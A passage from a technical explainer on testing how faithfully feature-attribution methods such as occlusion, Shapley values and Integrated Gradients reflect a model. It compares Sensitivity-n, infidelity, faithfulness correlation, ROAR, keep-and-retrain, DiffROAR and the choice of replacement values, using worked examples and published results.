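| $x_1, x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| All three | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

For single features, the occlusion scores equal the drops, so the correlation is +1. For pairs it is −1, because the pair whose removal causes the largest drop has the lowest total score. The Shapley values correlate at −1 for single features, because $x_3$ has the largest effect and the smallest score, and at +1 for pairs. The correlations are this extreme only because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, which leaves two distinct points for each group size, and a straight line always fits two points. Real inputs give values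 in between, but the sign can still differ between group sizes.

Averaged over $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, both methods score 0, as random scores would on average. Yet each method is a perfect guide to one kind of removal and a misleading guide to the other. Someone who plans to change one feature at a time needs the result at small $n$, while someone covering whole regions of an image needs the result at large $n$. Unlike the full curve, the average also depends on which sizes the tester includes. If the sizes are evenly spaced up to 40,000 pixels, half of them lie above 20,000, but if each size is a fixed multiple of the one before, half lie below 200.

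Scores can have a correlation of 1 without satisfying Sensitivity-n. The Shapley values have a correlation of 1 for pairs, but they predict a drop of 0.9 where the actual drop is 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number does not change the correlation. Adding the same number to every score does not change it either, because every group at a given $n$ is the same size.

Ancona and colleagues found correlations close to 1 for at least some $n$ and concluded that inputs contain negative evidence, which signed scores report correctly. But adding the same constant to every score until none was negative would give the same curve, so the correlations are weak evidence for this conclusion. Their better evidence is that removing pixels with negative scores from the handwritten zero raised the output.

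### Which methods did well in the original experiments

Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT. The last two pass scores backwards through the network. ε-LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and DeepLIFT distributes the difference between each unit's activation and its activation on a reference input.

They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on handwritten digits, each with four activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. They also used a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the much larger Inception V3 for ImageNet. For text, they trained two classifiers of film reviews, a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that processes words in sequence.

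Occlusion had the highest correlation for very small groups, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in every experiment. On the simpler models, it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized groups. Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for effects that involve many features at once, which is consistent with the crossing curves for the handwritten zero.

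On the shallow text network, all the methods gave the same scores, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every $n$. Ancona and colleagues conclude that this network is nearly linear, with each word contributing independently of its context. More generally, if occlusion scores still correlate at nearly 1 with the effect of removing large groups, the model's features probably interact little, and the choice between these attribution methods makes little difference.

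Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT produced very similar scores on most networks, which makes DeepLIFT a faster substitute. The exception was the LSTM, whose gates multiply one signal by another. This version of DeepLIFT loses completeness when signals multiply. Ancona and colleagues show the failure on $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$, where ReLU keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. They advise against using this version on networks that multiply signals.

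ε-LRP failed on networks with sigmoid or softplus activations. This method divides a unit's score among its inputs in proportion to their share of the unit's total input, and a small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. Ancona and colleagues prove that the result equals gradient times input with one substitution. Where the gradient uses the slope of the activation function $a$, ε-LRP uses the ratio $a(z)/z$, with $z$ the unit's total input. For ReLU the ratio and the slope are the same, so the two methods agree. A sigmoid, however, has the value 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio becomes enormous nearby. At $z = 0.01$ it is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Softplus is about 0.69 at zero and has the same problem. Ancona and colleagues suspect that these large ratios explain why the scores piled up on a few pixels. The hyperbolic tangent passes through zero, so its ratio stays bounded.

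On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods did poorly. Ancona and colleagues report that the methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong and produced heatmaps full of fine-grained noise. The scores may be that bad on a large network, but the test may also partly explain the poor results, because this experiment had the most pixels and scattered pixels are a poor choice of group in a photograph.

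### Squared error instead of correlation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned the comparison into a single error measure. They wanted to allow changes other than setting features to zero, and they note that a correlation is harder to optimise than a squared error. Their measure, infidelity, is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

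and lower values are better. The random vector $I$ contains the amount that the tester subtracts from each feature. $\Phi_i$ is a score per unit of feature $i$, like a gradient, so $I^\top\Phi$ is the predicted change in output. To remove a group with zero as the replacement value, the tester sets $I_i = x_i$ for its members and $I_i = 0$ for everything else. The product $x_i\Phi_i$ then takes the place of the attribution score $R_i$.

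In the three-feature model every $x_i$ is 1, so the two kinds of score are equal. The last column of the table below gives the mean squared error over the six groups of one or two features.

| Scores for $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | Correlation, $n = 1$ | Correlation, $n = 2$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 0, 0, 0.4 | +1 | −1 | 0.167 |
| Shapley values: 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | −1 | +1 | 0.167 |
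| Shapley values doubled: 1, 1, 0.8 | −1 | +1 | 1.180 |
| Zero for every feature | undefined | undefined | 0.247 |
| 0.267 for every feature | undefined | undefined | 0.069 |
| Scores with the lowest error: 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | −1 | +1 | 0.067 |

Occlusion and Shapley values have the same squared error, $1/6$. Occlusion makes one error of 1, on the pair $x_1, x_2$, while the Shapley values make four errors of 0.5. Doubling the Shapley values does not change either correlation but multiplies the squared error by seven. This sensitivity to scale is an advantage if the scores are supposed to be in units of the model's output. It unfairly penalizes a method such as Grad-CAM, whose scores have no such units but may still be proportional to the right answer.

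Equal scores of 0.267 do not show which feature matters, yet their error is less than half that of either attribution method. Squared error is lower when scores match the average size of the drop, and equal scores can match it well. Infidelity tests therefore need a control that gives every feature the single best value, since a random ranking would not reveal this problem.

Correlation has a similar weakness when the tester mixes groups of different sizes. Over all six groups, the Shapley values correlate at 0.71, occlusion at 0.10 and equal scores at 0.70. Larger groups tend to have larger sums and larger drops, so equal scores look informative. Sensitivity-n avoids this by computing a separate correlation for each $n$.

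### The choice of perturbation determines the winner

Yeh and colleagues derive the scores with the lowest possible infidelity. Provided that the matrix is invertible, they are

$$\Phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\big].$$

This is the formula for a linear regression of the output changes on the perturbations, without a constant term. Yeh and colleagues write it in terms of Integrated Gradients and describe it as a smoothed version of that method, related to SmoothGrad. They also show that several familiar methods are each optimal for some choice of $I$.

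| What the tester changes | Scores with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| One feature by a very small amount | The gradient |
| One feature, set to zero | Occlusion |
| Everything at once, moved to the reference input | Any scores that satisfy completeness |
| Random groups with Shapley weights | Shapley values |

The last row depends on the Shapley weight being infinite for the group that contains every feature, which in effect forces the scores to satisfy completeness. With three features, the other six groups have equal weight, as in the three-feature calculation above. In that calculation, $(0.3, 0.3, 0.2)$ has the lowest error, but it adds up to only 0.8. When the scores have to add up to 1.4, the Shapley values have the lowest error.

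A comparison by infidelity is therefore partly decided when the tester chooses the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from images and included in the comparison the explanation that minimises infidelity for square patches. On CIFAR-10 it had an infidelity of 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet it scored 0.04, and the next best method 0.15. They point out that this is what one would expect, and they confirmed that SHAP wins under its own weighting. A more informative result is that SmoothGrad, which does not optimise infidelity, lowered it in most comparisons and never raised it. For the gradient on CIFAR-10 it fell from 15.99 to 13.94. (They also measure "max-sensitivity", the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Sensitivity-n.)

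Yeh and colleagues also checked infidelity against human judgement. They made composite pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model that relied on the animal and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half each model used. With the explanation that minimised infidelity, 88% of the guesses were correct, while the gradient, its SmoothGrad version and Integrated Gradients gave between 47% and 53%, no better than chance. Yeh and colleagues take this as support for the measure. However, the perturbations removed exactly the left or the right half of the picture, so the explanation that minimised infidelity had been fitted to the same two options people were choosing between. Each explanation also received only 32 guesses, and the scores of the other three differed by only one or two correct guesses.

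### Faithfulness correlation and the size of the group

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, kept the correlation but used only one group size. Their measure, often called faithfulness correlation, is

$$\operatorname{corr}_{S:\,|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} R_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big).$$

Faithfulness correlation is one point on the Sensitivity-n curve, except that the tester chooses the replacement value. Bhatt and colleagues use a random sample of groups and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate because the sample leaves some groups out. A table with 30 columns has about 30 million groups of ten. The correlation means little unless the tester reports $n$. On the three-feature model, occlusion can score above or below Shapley values depending on $n$.

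In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) group infidelity and faithfulness correlation under "correspondence", because both test whether the scores predict or track changes in the output. They separate these from tests such as AOPC, which check whether removing the top features lowers the output. To show that the two kinds of test can disagree, they construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so scores of $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ have an infidelity of zero for single-feature removals. Yet removing the two features with the highest scores lowers the output by only 14. Two other sets of scores have worse infidelities, 25.5 and 28, but removing their top two features lowers the output by more, 15 and 19 respectively. Interactions again cause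 the reversal, since removing the last two features lowers the output by a total of 3 when they are removed separately and by 19 when they are removed together.

Shanklin and colleagues also found that a practical procedure contains an implicit choice of group sizes. Lenders in the United States must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley contributions, measured against an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of reasons, this method ranks the possible notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation that draws groups of all sizes with Shapley weights. (Equal scores gain no advantage from the mixture of sizes here, because every notice names the same number of factors.) Those weights favour very small and very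 large groups. With ten factors, a group of one is nearly three times as likely to be drawn as a group of five. A bank that adopts the procedure adopts this weighting too, so it would need a reason to give less weight to factors that act in medium-sized groups.

### Single pixels, patches and segments

Yeh and colleagues argue that removing random pixels from an image may be "somewhat meaningless", because the surrounding pixels preserve most of the information. Random groups also tend to remove similar amounts of an object. Suppose an object covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the tester removes 1,024 pixels at random. On average, 51 of them lie on the object, with a standard deviation of about 7. Nearly every group removes between 1% and 3% of the object, scattered so thinly that its shape remains visible, so the differences in output between groups have little to do with the object.

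If the tester removes the same number of pixels in 16 tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the average number of object pixels removed is still 51, but the standard deviation rises to about 56. Some groups miss the object completely and others remove two or three solid pieces of it, so there are now real differences between groups for the scores to predict.

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) found this difference on two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in *Restricting the Flow*. The correlations for all methods stayed below 0.1 with single pixels but rose to about 0.3 with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. Values below 0.1 are hard to interpret for a single image because, with 100 groups, even scores unrelated to the model would typically produce a correlation about 0.1 away from zero. Averaging over a thousand images reduces this error to about 0.003, so the test can still separate methods on average,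 but it cannot show whether the explanation of a particular image is good.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) removed random segments, which are regions that an algorithm outlines based on the image's content. They report that this version, Seg-Sensitivity-n, separates signal from noise better than the original Sensitivity-n on datasets with large images. They define a segment's score as the average of its pixels' scores. Using the sum instead would keep the original meaning of Sensitivity-n, because removing a large segment usually has more effect than removing a small one with the same average.

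Regions also have the drawback of making the test coarser, as patches do in a deletion test, and the tile size can favour a method that uses the same patches. Schulz and colleagues, for example, included occlusion with 8 by 8 pixel patches among their methods, and its scores measure the same kind of removal as a test that removes one such tile.

It remains unclear how much of the weak result on Inception V3 came from using single pixels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, ran Sensitivity-n on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and 200 groups for each $n$. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, had relatively low correlations, while Grad-CAM and two methods based on information theory had high ones. Their own method, one of those two, had the highest correlation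 once the groups exceeded about 100 pixels. Removing random pixels can therefore still distinguish between methods. The result also shows that completeness guarantees little about removing only some of the pixels, since Integrated Gradients predicts the effect of removing all of them but predicted the effect of partial removal poorly on this network.

Because film reviews vary in length, Zhang and colleagues removed a fixed percentage of the words instead of a fixed number. They conclude from Sensitivity-n and two other tests that methods with strong theoretical foundations, such as Shapley approximations, do not identify the important features in images. The Sensitivity-n results show only how a fixed network responds to images with random pixels missing. Using larger groups or more samples cannot show whether the network would respond differently if it had seen such images during training.

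## Removing features and retraining the model

A retraining test trains a new network on images with features missing, so that the altered test images are familiar to it. ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced, is the best-known version and is still used. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a ROAR result on CIFAR-10 as evidence for a new attribution method.

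### The ROAR procedure

1. Train a network on the original training images.
2. Use this network to score every pixel of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
3. Choose a percentage $t$. In each image, replace the highest-scored $t$% of the pixels with the channel mean, which is the average value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network with the same architecture, from random initial weights, on the altered training images.
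5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 five times and average the accuracies, because training involves chance.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and for every ranking in the comparison. The comparison includes the two controls, random order and the edge filter (a Sobel filter).

The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method does on the test, and it should at least beat both controls.

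The importance scores all come from the original network and are not recalculated after retraining. In the pseudocode in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), the scores explain the class that the original network predicts, so the true labels of the test images don't affect which pixels are removed.

A deletion test gives a curve for each image, but ROAR gives only one accuracy for the whole dataset at each $t$. ROAR can therefore be used to compare attribution methods, but not to evaluate a single explanation.

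### The case for retraining

Hooker and colleagues start from the usual assumption in machine learning that training and test data come from the same distribution. A network treats a grey pixel as missing information only if it has learned to do so during training. If its training images contained no scattered grey pixels, adding them at test time creates an unfamiliar pattern that may disrupt the prediction whatever the pixels cover.

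A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified clean images with 76.68% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to classify most images correctly, but the original network could not use it.

Distribution shift may not explain the whole gap of 63 percentage points. Retraining gets the network used to grey pixels, but it also lets the network learn to recognise objects from remaining cues that the original may never have used. The experiment does not separate these effects. The gap does show that a large drop in a fixed network's accuracy is poor evidence that the removed pixels held most of the information.

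### What the new network reveals about the old one

The retrained network is still not the one for which the importance scores were computed. Hooker and colleagues defend the test by considering what each outcome would imply.

If accuracy drops after retraining, proponents of remove-and-retrain consider it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. There is a good argument for this. Suppose the original network had ignored all the removed pixels. It would then classify the altered images as well as the intact ones, and retraining could produce a network at least that good. So if retraining works about as well as the original training did, a drop means that the original network used at least some of the removed pixels. The drop does not show which ones, and its size does not measure how much the network relied on them. For example, an attribution method could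 increase the drop by also giving high scores to informative pixels that the original network never used.

If accuracy does not drop, the original network may still have relied on the removed pixels, as the forecasting model relied on the Celsius column.

In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews of the paper, one reviewer gave an example from image classification. In a dataset called decoy MNIST, a network can learn to classify handwritten digits from pixels in the corner of the image instead of the digit itself. A faithful explanation of this network would highlight the corner. But when the tester removes those pixels and retrains, the new network can use the digit instead, and accuracy stays high. ROAR would therefore give a bad score to an explanation that correctly exposed a fault in the original network. This makes ROAR alone a poor basis for choosing an attribution method to look for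 such faults.

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing replacement values, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* interprets ROAR more broadly, taking a low ROAR curve to show that its method finds the features essential to the model's decisions.

Hooker and colleagues also exclude some kinds of model. Some training procedures select certain features and produce a model that ignores the rest, like the forecasting model that put all its weight on the Celsius column. For such models, they recommend masking the ignored inputs before retraining. In the ice-cream table, this means blanking the Fahrenheit column first, so that the new model cannot use it in place of the Celsius column. For decision stumps, which are very small decision trees, they recommend recalculating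 the scores after every round of retraining, because otherwise a random ranking can appear to beat the best possible one. They consider neither step necessary for deep networks, which allow every input to contribute.

### An example with 16 features

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on their artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label. The value of feature $i$ in each example is

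$$x_i = d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,(a_i z + \epsilon).$$

The label $y$ depends only on whether the hidden number $z$ is positive. The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are the same for every example. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so $z$ affects only the first four features. The distractor $\eta$ is unrelated to the label but enters all 16 features without the factor of 0.1. The term $\epsilon$ is noise.

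One test of remove-and-retrain (ROAR) used a least-squares model and removed features in three orders: the correct ranking, a random ranking, and the correct ranking reversed. The reversed ranking is the worst possible because it removes the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing features in this order still lowered accuracy quickly, so a deletion test would have rated the ranking as good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone, so ROAR showed that the ranking was bad.

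Unfamiliar inputs don't fully explain why the fixed model failed. Suppose $\mathbf{a}$ is 1 for the first four features and 0 for the rest, $\mathbf{d}$ is 1 everywhere except the fourth place, where it is −1, and each feature has its own noise. Up to a common scale, the best linear model gives the first three features a weight of 0.875, the fourth a weight of 1.125, and each of the other 12 a weight of −0.125. These 12 contain no information about $z$, but they do contain the distractor $\eta$, and the model uses them to cancel $\eta$ in the first four.

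| Features and model | Signal in the output | Distractor in the output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 features, original model | $0.375z$ | About 0 | 85% |
| First four only, original model | $0.375z$ | $1.5\eta$ | 58% |
| First four only, retrained model | $0.3z$ | About 0 | 83% |

When the tester replaces the 12 features with their mean of zero, the original model no longer cancels the distractor, which is then four times as strong as the signal. A retrained model can cancel it by weighting the four remaining features differently, so it loses only two percentage points.

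Hooker and colleagues describe the result without retraining as an incorrect evaluation of the ranking. It is incorrect if the ranking is supposed to show which features carry information about the label. But the original model's output does depend on the 12 uninformative features, and the fixed-model test detected this. The example is good evidence that ROAR measures information in the data, but not that the deletion test gives the wrong answer about the trained model.

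### The 2019 results

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They evaluated 18 estimators, most of them variants of three basic methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, a backward pass that blocks negative gradients at every ReLU. Some variants, including SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image. VarGrad uses the variance of the scores. The researchers trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

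The table gives the accuracy in per cent after removing the highest-scored 90% of the pixels and retraining. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are the versions based on the plain gradient.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
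| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Hooker and colleagues write that all three basic methods did worse than a random ranking at every percentage of pixels removed, although their full results show that Guided Backprop did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% were removed. On Birdsnap, a network trained without the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest was still right 60% of the time, compared with 38% when a random 90% were removed. Without retraining, all three methods had appeared to work, because accuracy fell steeply.

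Plain SmoothGrad made the gradient and Integrated Gradients perform worse. It improved Guided Backprop, lowering accuracy on Birdsnap from 59.76% to 47.71% with 90% of the pixels removed, but Guided Backprop still did worse than a random ranking of pixels. With SmoothGrad applied to the gradient, Birdsnap accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels was 65.02%, less than two percentage points below the accuracy on clean images. Squaring the noisy maps before averaging them lowered the 65.02% to 12.40%.

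Squaring alone does not explain this difference. When Hooker and colleagues squared a single map, which is equivalent to ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores, the basic methods did only slightly better than random. They noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image, but left the explanation for future work. Two NeurIPS reviewers suspected that ROAR might favour coarse maps in general and asked for a test with Grad-CAM.

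Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. Grad-CAM did far better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which left the objects recognisable. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that smooth maps cover an object completely, whereas grainy maps leave parts of it visible between the removed pixels. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not drop until they had removed 70% of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP or Guided Backprop.

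The poor results for the basic methods are therefore reproducible, but later researchers dispute that they reflect poor explanations. Cai and colleagues attribute them largely to informative pixels with negative scores, which ROAR leaves in the image. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map often improves its ROAR score, although blurring cannot add information about the model. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) points to mask leakage, where a retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed region. The 2019 ranking is best read as ordering the methods by how much label information they removed under one protocol. Sarpong and Commey, however, call ROAR one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria because it explicitly controls for distribution shift.

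### Keeping the top features instead

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keep-and-retrain (KAR), in which the tester keeps the highest-scored pixels, replaces the rest with the mean, and trains a new network on the result. A good method should preserve accuracy in this test, so higher values are better. The next table gives accuracy in per cent with the top 10% of pixels kept.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
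|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 37.24 | 68.13 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79 | 44.81 | 69.08 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 57.51 | 78.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 62.64 | 82.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 62.59 | 77.31 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.25 | 55.32 | 73.05 |

Hooker and colleagues concluded that KAR is much worse than ROAR at distinguishing between attribution methods, because it produces more similar accuracies. With a tenth of the pixels left on Birdsnap, accuracy varied across methods by about 18 percentage points under KAR and 60 under ROAR. They think it is easier to find some features worth keeping than to find the ones whose removal reduces accuracy most.

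The order of the methods also changed, which matters more than the narrower range. With 10% of the pixels kept, on every dataset, all three basic methods beat the random control and Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad-Squared. Someone who ran only KAR would have recommended the methods that scored below random in ROAR.

Both tables describe images with a tenth of their pixels left, so their rows can be compared directly. For Integrated Gradients on ImageNet, networks reached 70.38% accuracy with the highest-scored tenth and 68.20% with the lowest-scored tenth, compared with 63.6% for a random tenth. One possible reason is that the lowest scores are strongly negative, so the pixels at both ends of the ranking may lie on the object, while those with scores near zero lie in the background.

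Cai and colleagues, who write KEAR for keep-and-retrain, argue that a method has to find all the features relevant to the task to do well on ROAR, but only has to rank influential features highly to do well on keep-and-retrain. In the ice-cream example, scores that picked out the Celsius column and ignored the Fahrenheit column would describe the original model correctly and pass keep-and-retrain, but they would fail ROAR. This is a good reason to prefer keep-and-retrain when the aim is to explain a particular model.

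They also retrained networks on three small image datasets. Keep-and-retrain consistently ranked Integrated Gradients above SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, whereas the ranking under ROAR changed from one dataset to another. They had expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds, so they took the result as support for keep-and-retrain. This support is weak because it assumes that Integrated Gradients produces better explanations, which is one of the things such a test is meant to check.

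### DiffROAR

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combined the two tests to check the order of a ranking. They wanted to know whether pixels with larger gradients, regardless of sign, really matter more. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares what a network can learn from the top of the ranking with what it can learn from the bottom:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{Acc}(\text{top } k\% \text{ kept}) - \text{Acc}(\text{bottom } k\% \text{ kept}).$$

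Each term is the test accuracy of a network trained on images in which the other pixels are zero. In the terms of Hooker and colleagues, the first is KAR with $k$% of the pixels kept and the second is ROAR with $(100 - k)$% removed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Select the top $k$% and the bottom $k$% of the pixels in each image.
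3. Make two altered datasets, one with only the top pixels and one with only the bottom pixels.
4. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second test accuracy from the first.

The value is positive when the top-ranked pixels are more useful than the bottom-ranked ones, negative when they are less useful, and zero on average for a random ranking. Shah and colleagues argue that the replacement value should not affect the result, because both datasets have the same number of pixels replaced in the same way. Their findings on CIFAR-10 did not change when they used random noise instead of zeros.

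Reporting only the difference between the two accuracies can also hide what produces it. In the 2019 ImageNet results, the difference at $k = 10$ was 52 percentage points for SmoothGrad-Squared and 2 for Integrated Gradients. But the top tenth chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared was no more useful than a random tenth, so its large difference came entirely from how little information was in the features it ranked lowest. Both accuracies should therefore appear alongside the difference, together with the accuracy for a random selection.

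### Standard and adversarially trained networks

Shah and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it, so that it learns to resist such changes. They used fully connected networks on SVHN (small photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes). They averaged every result over five runs.

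For the ordinary networks, the results depended on the dataset. DiffROAR was positive at every $k$ below 100% on SVHN, but on Fashion MNIST the gradient ranking was mostly no better than random. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, DiffROAR was negative when $k$ was below about 40%, meaning that a network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from the same number of pixels with the largest.

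Adversarially trained networks had much higher DiffROAR than ordinary ones. On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, the difference was roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. Training against larger perturbations increased DiffROAR further on all four datasets. Adversarial training also raised it for three other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. At $k = 20$, the ordinary versions scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while the adversarially trained versions scored about 15. Changing the learning rate and other training settings did not alter the conclusions.

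Shah and colleagues got less consistent results when they skipped the retraining. The gradient rankings of the fully connected networks then looked sound for both kinds of training, even on Fashion MNIST, where the ordinary network's ranking had been no better than random in the test with retraining. Shah and colleagues suspect that the cause is distribution shift, which is most severe when few pixels remain.

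These experiments are a reason to distrust plain gradient rankings on ordinary image classifiers. Adversarial training produces a different network, so it does not repair the explanation of an existing one. In these experiments, the adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on clean images.

The findings also depend on Shah and colleagues' explicit assumption that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They cite research in which separate training runs of one architecture learned similar features. That makes the assumption more plausible, but a network may still learn different features when 80% or 90% of each training image is missing.

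### BlockMNIST

To test the gradients without relying on this assumption, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other, the null block, contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

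Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Almost none of their predictions changed when Shah and colleagues set the whole null block to zero, so the digit alone determined the predicted class. But the gradients of the ordinary networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

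Shah and colleagues call the first result feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. A network that has to recognise a digit in either position must be able to respond to changes in both, and the gradient measures the response to a small change. To test this explanation, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, with the digit always at the top. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it no longer highlighted the null block. These networks had also learned to use only the top block, since their accuracy fell to about 55%, barely above chance, when the digit was at the bottom.

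Leakage also occurs with attribution methods other than plain gradients. Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion all highlighted the null block on ordinary BlockMNIST networks, but none did when the digit was always at the top or the network was adversarially trained.

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has $d$ blocks, and the signal appears in one randomly chosen block from the first half, never in the second half. They show that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the widest possible margin while having a gradient that is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second. The gradient therefore shows where the signal can appear across the dataset, but not where it is in the input being explained.

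The BlockMNIST result leaves open whether the null block affects the logit. Setting the block to zero left the predicted class unchanged, but the gradients explain the logit, which can change without affecting the class. If the logit did change, some of the scores on the null block would be faithful to the network's output even though the block does not influence the decision. The occlusion result makes this a real possibility, because occlusion scores are themselves changes in the output.

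## What to put in place of a removed feature

Most tests so far have replaced removed pixels with zero or a mean. Changing only the replacement value can reverse a ranking, even on a linear model. For example, suppose $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, with pixel brightnesses $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. Replacing one pixel with black (0) lowers the output by 0.9 for $x_1$ and by 1.0 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ looks more important. With mid-grey (0.5), the drops are 0.4 and 0, so $x_1$ looks more important. Both rankings are correct relative to the replacement value used.

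*Back to the Baseline* reports the same instability on ImageNet. It compares deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 images, using replacements including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels and filters that keep part of the image's frequency spectrum. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

### Distribution shift

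When removing a feature lowers a fixed model's score, the cause can be lost information or distribution shift, meaning that the altered image looks unlike the images the model was trained on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes this point about pixel flipping.

The shift also depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that scattered random removal can change a prediction more than orderly removal. An attribution method that selects one compact region may therefore score worse than the random control because of the shape of its mask. A control that removes random compact regions of the same size would be fairer.

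| Replacement | What the model receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Black patches | Dark pixels hardly change, and the patches may resemble an object |
| Dataset mean | Flat, greyish patches | The patches remain easy to see |
| Noise or a random colour | Speckled or coloured patches | The fill adds patterns of its own |
| Blur | A softened copy of the same region | Some of the information stays in the image |
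| Content from another image | Natural patches in the wrong place | The patches may be evidence for another class |
| Interpolation from nearby pixels | A smooth continuation of the surroundings | It can restore smooth areas |
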